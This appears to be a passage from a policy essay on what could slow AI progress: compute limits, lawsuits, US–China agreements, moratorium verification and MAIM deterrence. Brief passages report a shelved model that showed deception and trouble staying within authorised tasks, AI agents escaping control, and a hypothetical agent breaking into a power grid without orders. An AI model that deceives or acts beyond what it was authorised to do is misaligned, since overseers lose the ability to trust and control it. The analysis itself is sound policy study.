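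OpenAI's later *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is more informative because it reports how often agents succeed. When researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users.

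Doubling the success rate in seven months is impressive, but it doesn't mean that research goes twice as fast. Suppose agents did a share *f* of all research work instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go

1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. If *f* were 46%, that would be 1.9 times, and if it were 90%, ten times. The work that agents can't do therefore limits the whole process until very little of it is left. And 46% is not really *f*. It leaves out the tasks researchers chose not to hand over, the time they spent checking the results, and longer work such as deciding which questions to pursue.

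Agents also need compute. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, according to Gear Live, and OpenAI's November report put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Chips that run agents can't train models at the same time. Even if agents produce ten times as many ideas, researchers still have to test them, and a test that needs thousands of chips for a month will still take a month. Agents could help by finding tests that need less compute or by making training more efficient. The main uncertainty in any forecast of AI progress is whether those improvements would be enough to turn a gradual slowdown into a sudden acceleration.

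### How quickly can organisations change?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

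Some evidence for this comes from the energy industry, which has a lot to gain from AI. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more of it. Even with a better model, a utility still has to train its staff and clean up its records.

This argument is about the effects of AI, so it could be right even if models keep getting better. But slow adoption could also slow the models. If a hospital takes five years to reorganise around AI, it may not pay much for AI until then, while the companies that built the data centres have to pay their lenders now. Investors who expected quick returns might stop funding the next generation of models even though the current one works. Anyone who thinks revenue from AI will fund further progress has to assume that customers change fast enough or that investors are patient.

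### Neighbours, courts and safety tests

Public opposition affects AI mostly through data centres, because people can object to a building near their homes more easily than to a model. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs. According to the group Data Center Watch, local opposition delayed $46 billion of American projects and blocked another $18 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. A company that can't build in one county can often build in another. Opposition would matter much more if it became national policy. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but they may not vote on that opinion.

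Lawsuits could have a more sudden effect. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, from Claims Journal, reports that the suit uses California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Few judges would grant such an order, and the companies would appeal at once. Ordinary claims for damages are more likely to succeed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. If they win, OpenAI would probably spend more on safeguards and release some products later, but would have little reason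 to stop training models.

Companies also choose to delay models. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* mentions more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision delayed a commercial release, but OpenAI kept developing models throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules, Kahn reports. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to its rivals.

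### What would slow progress, and what could stop it?

The estimates for compute and algorithms give a rough idea of how much a shortage would matter. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, the effect is the same as doubling the supply that often. The table combines this with different growth rates for compute and shows how long a developer would take to halve a model's avoidable error, using the original estimate that this requires 90 times as much compute.

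| Growth in compute | Doubling time of compute | Doubling time with better algorithms | Time to halve avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 9 months | 4.2 months | 27 months |
| AI electricity use keeps growing 50% a year | 11 months | 4.6 months | 30 months |
| AI electricity use triples by 2030 | 15 months | 5.2 months | 34 months |
| No growth at all | Never | 8 months | 52 months |

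On these numbers, the electricity shortage the IEA expects would slow progress by about a fifth, and a complete freeze in compute would cut the pace roughly in half. The freeze would probably slow progress even more than that, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some algorithms help only when models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes much of the past improvement to such algorithms. Automated research could instead speed up progress.

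Memory and packaging shortages would affect AI progress much as an electricity shortage would, but would probably end sooner. A market crash could slow progress for longer, because it would cut orders for chips, power stations and memory factories at the same time, and those industries would need years to recover. Lawsuits and local opposition would mostly cause delays of months.

Progress could nearly stop if larger models stopped gaining useful abilities and investors noticed. Developers would then have neither the money for bigger experiments nor a good reason to run them, as happened with expert systems in the late 1980s. The results of 2026 make that unlikely in the next year or two, but they are weak evidence of what a model costing a hundred times as much could do. A court or government could also order a halt while the technology was still improving. If only one country did so, developers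 elsewhere could continue with the chips they had, so a lasting halt would need the United States and China to act together.

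## Can rivals agree to slow down?

The United States and China can reach agreements about AI, but nothing they agreed in 2026 limits how fast either country develops it. The two governments promised to discuss the risks, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to Washington, to keep people involved in major military decisions. An agreed slowdown would need inspections of a kind that nobody has tried on AI, although many of the methods exist. The more immediate obstacle is Trump's opposition to international limits, which makes such an agreement unlikely while he is president but doesn't show that rivals could never reliably make one.

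### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they announced new channels for consultation, though specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure what these would achieve. Shortly before the two leaders met again in Washington in September, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a hotline for emergencies such as AI agents escaping control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

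On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

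The two governments published slightly different versions of the agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement to stop building superintelligence, because the US government now uses that term for AI in general.

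Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. In mid-November officials still hadn't explained who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even so, a hotline could prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it before Beijing decided how to respond, although Beijing would still have to believe it.

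In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would make it easier to agree later on which models are dangerous, but they wouldn't prevent either country from releasing a model that fails them.

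Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. The next day Bessent said both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes neither leader on military decisions. Xi called only for the two countries to work together on the security risks of AI and to keep AI under human control.

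The public evidence for the military agreement comes only from the American side, and Bessent's wording is vague. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets would count as "involved", and nobody has explained which actions are "major". Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reported that Bessent also said the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

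Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said he opposed regulation that would stifle it, though reports differ on which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would include American laws, while Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would exclude them. The second version fits better with the September warning by his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

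Unlike Washington, Beijing says it wants international rules for AI. In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and in September a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should play the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). Beijing gives up little by taking this position while Washington refuses, and limits on the most advanced models would restrict American companies first. Still, an American president who wanted an agreement could start from China's stated position. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes, and neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue.

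As of 5 December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Trump says Xi will attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Patrick reported in July that Washington had cut down the summit's agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). Trump and Xi also have a trade truce that expires on 10 January. George Chen, a consultant, expects them to start with easier subjects such as farm products, which could build trust for harder ones (quoted in Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

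### Declarations, proposals and a bill

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

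Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists subjects for the compact, including human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The compact could limit development if governments agreed to act on the results of the independent checks, but Britain has not proposed a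 halt.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Casar has since made it a priority for the next Congress to ban only AI that builds better AI. Republicans lost seats in November's midterm elections, but Trump could veto either ban, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

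| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Both governments have agreed to it | No, it covers views and testing methods |
| US–China incident channel | Both have agreed to it, without public details | No, it manages accidents |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Only Washington has described it | No, it restricts one use of AI |
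| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies have signed | No, it manages risks |
| UN framework | Guterres has appealed for one | Not yet clear |
| Manchester Compact | Britain plans to propose it in 2027 | Not as described so far |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Yes, in the United States |

Measures that manage risks, such as a hotline between governments, could make it easier for rivals to agree on a limit. In a trust game, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and officials who have handled a few incidents together have better grounds for expecting restraint. But a government could also cite the hotline as proof that it has dealt with the danger and doesn't need to slow down.

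### Is fear of losing control changing policy?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but the statement doesn't call for the United States to stop alone.

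Polls show that many Americans share the worry. The institute's 2025 poll found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but that 2023 poll was about whether AI posed risks to humanity, which 61% thought it did. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. These results are good evidence that worry is widespread, but they don't reliably show that it is growing, because the pollsters asked different questions.

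China shows signs of concern too. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The Party controls the journal closely, so its editors must at least have thought the subject acceptable, though one essay isn't a policy. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

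Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings have already triggered political action. They cite Biden's October 2023 order, which made developers share safety-test results with the government, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the next month. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the declaration set no limits on AI development. Britain and the United States also set up institutes that still test models, though both governments have dropped "safety" from the institutes' names.

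When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China is still carrying out AI Plus, and companies in both countries are spending more than they did in 2025. Leaders seem worried enough to want warnings of an accident, which require almost no sacrifice, but not yet worried enough to give up a model they expect to be useful.

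### What would inspectors have to check?

A moratorium needs a rule that inspectors can check. Inspectors can measure compute but have no reliable way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence, so many proposals would forbid training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to find the chips and then establish what they were being used for.

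*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways to check compliance by how much cooperation they require. Governments can study satellite images, customs records and electricity use without asking anyone's permission. They need the other country's consent to inspect its data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Other methods would require changing the chips themselves to report their location or what they are being used for.

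New chips would be fairly easy to count because so few factories make them, but chips that customers already have are harder to count. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. Inspectors who began with that much uncertainty couldn't rule out a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips.

How much could a cheat do with a hidden data centre? An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so *N* of them need

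*T* / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

to perform *T* operations. The table shows how long a hidden data centre would need to repeat Grok 4's training run (*T* ≈ 5 × 10²⁶), assuming each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment uses 1.4 kilowatts.

| Hidden H100s | Electricity | Time with 2025 algorithms | Time with algorithms eight times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 4 years | 6 months |
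| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 5 months | 18 days |

A site that uses 140 megawatts needs as much electricity as the homes in a fair-sized city, so it is hard to hide from satellites and utility records. A 14-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary factory. It would be too slow to matter at first, but algorithms would become eight times as efficient in two years if they kept improving at their recent rate. A moratorium would probably slow that improvement by stopping the large experiments it partly depends on. Governments would still have to keep lowering the limit on compute or also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than a building.

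Inspectors could visit the large data centres that governments declared, but they would find the same chips whether a company was training a model or running one for customers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model's parameters and that the developer keep a log of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training and check that the results matched the saved records. This would work better for conventional training than for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempting practice tasks looks a lot like one serving customers.

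The developer also wouldn't want a rival's inspectors to have access to its parameters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and interviews and whistleblower programmes. The paper says that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment needed.

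Power monitoring can show that a data centre is busy. It can sometimes also show that the centre is training a model, because thousands of chips training one model together tend to raise and lower their electricity use in step. An operator could disguise this pattern with batteries or by running pointless calculations on idle chips. An on-site gas plant would keep the centre's consumption off the utility's records, though satellites could still detect the heat.

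Whistleblowers could reveal what machines miss. If each of a secret project's 1,000 employees had an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

With only 100 employees, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 18%, so replacing researchers with AI agents would also remove potential witnesses. In a country that punishes informers' families, every employee would be less likely to speak up. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, but by then it had been running for about 15 years.

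In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments could verify many of the possible agreements they examine, though the more demanding checks on large data centres would first need research and engineering. The main difficulty is letting inspectors confirm that a country is complying without revealing its military or commercial secrets to them. If they are right, a government that wanted a moratorium in a few years would have to start funding the research and engineering now. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a moratorium could be infeasible even if both states wanted one.

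### When would cheating pay?

Suppose that a government would gain *G* by cheating in secret and lose *L* if its rivals caught it. Cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, as it might be for a government that expected a decisive strategic advantage, detection has to be at least 80% likely. Four independent methods that each had a 40% chance of catching a cheat would together have an 87% chance. But the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that put a data centre underground with its own power plant could defeat several at once.

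A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions, an end to chip deliveries or, most importantly, other countries resuming their own programmes. That last threat deters violations only if those countries find out in time. A country that discovered a violation five months late would restart five months behind, and might also need months to reassemble its researchers. It could reduce this risk by keeping its staff and data centres ready, but those preparations would look suspicious.

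A country could also gain an advantage without breaking the rules by stockpiling chips, improving its algorithms on small models and starting a huge training run the day the moratorium ended. The *Statement on Superintelligence* gives no date for lifting the prohibition, so countries would have no fixed day to prepare for, but governments would have to agree on what counts as scientific consensus before lifting it.

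In a trust game, *G* is negative. A government that fears its own superintelligence would lose by cheating even if nobody found out, and it would want inspections mainly to check that its rivals shared this fear. It would also have to watch its own companies, whose investors might still expect to gain from cheating.

### Could threats do the work of a treaty?

Some strategists would rather rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. It is supposed to work as follows:

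1. Each major power watches its rivals' largest AI projects, mainly through espionage.
2. If a rival seems close to an AI that would let it dominate everyone else, the power sabotages the project. It might begin with a hidden cyberattack that spoils a training run and go on, if that failed, to attack power stations or data centres.
3. Because every power expects this response, none makes an open bid for dominance.

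Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They are sceptical of a voluntary moratorium, which they think would lack verification and enforcement, and they warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would invite Chinese sabotage. If MAIM worked, it would cap AI's abilities without a formal agreement. The prospect of sabotage did not stop Wang, one of the three co-authors, from joining Meta in June 2025 to lead its superintelligence work.

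Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is unsafe because governments can't see enough of each other's progress. Large data centres are visible, but DeepSeek's success with limited compute showed that they are an unreliable guide to what a laboratory can do. A government could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

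False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. If it is, spies raise the alarm 80% of the time, and if it isn't, they still raise it 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

Seven out of ten attacks would then hit a country that was doing nothing unusual. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes, but if AI were improving itself quickly, the attack might come too late.

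Sabotage may also achieve less than MAIM requires. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A developer could keep copies of its model in several places and resume training elsewhere. The drone attacks on Sber and Yandex show that data centres are easy to hit, but those happened during a war. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Tennessee would be an attack on American soil, and the US government might not accept it as a proportionate response to a training run.

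*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questions the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM would require a government to strike first over something a rival has built. Each side would then have reason to hide its data centres or finish its project before its rival noticed, and hidden data centres would make a later treaty harder to verify.

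Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines, and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about the red lines, since neither Cold War superpower knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons. But by the 1970s each could count the other's missiles fairly well. To make MAIM comparably safe, governments would need to know much more about each other's AI projects, and the easiest way to find out would be to let inspectors in.
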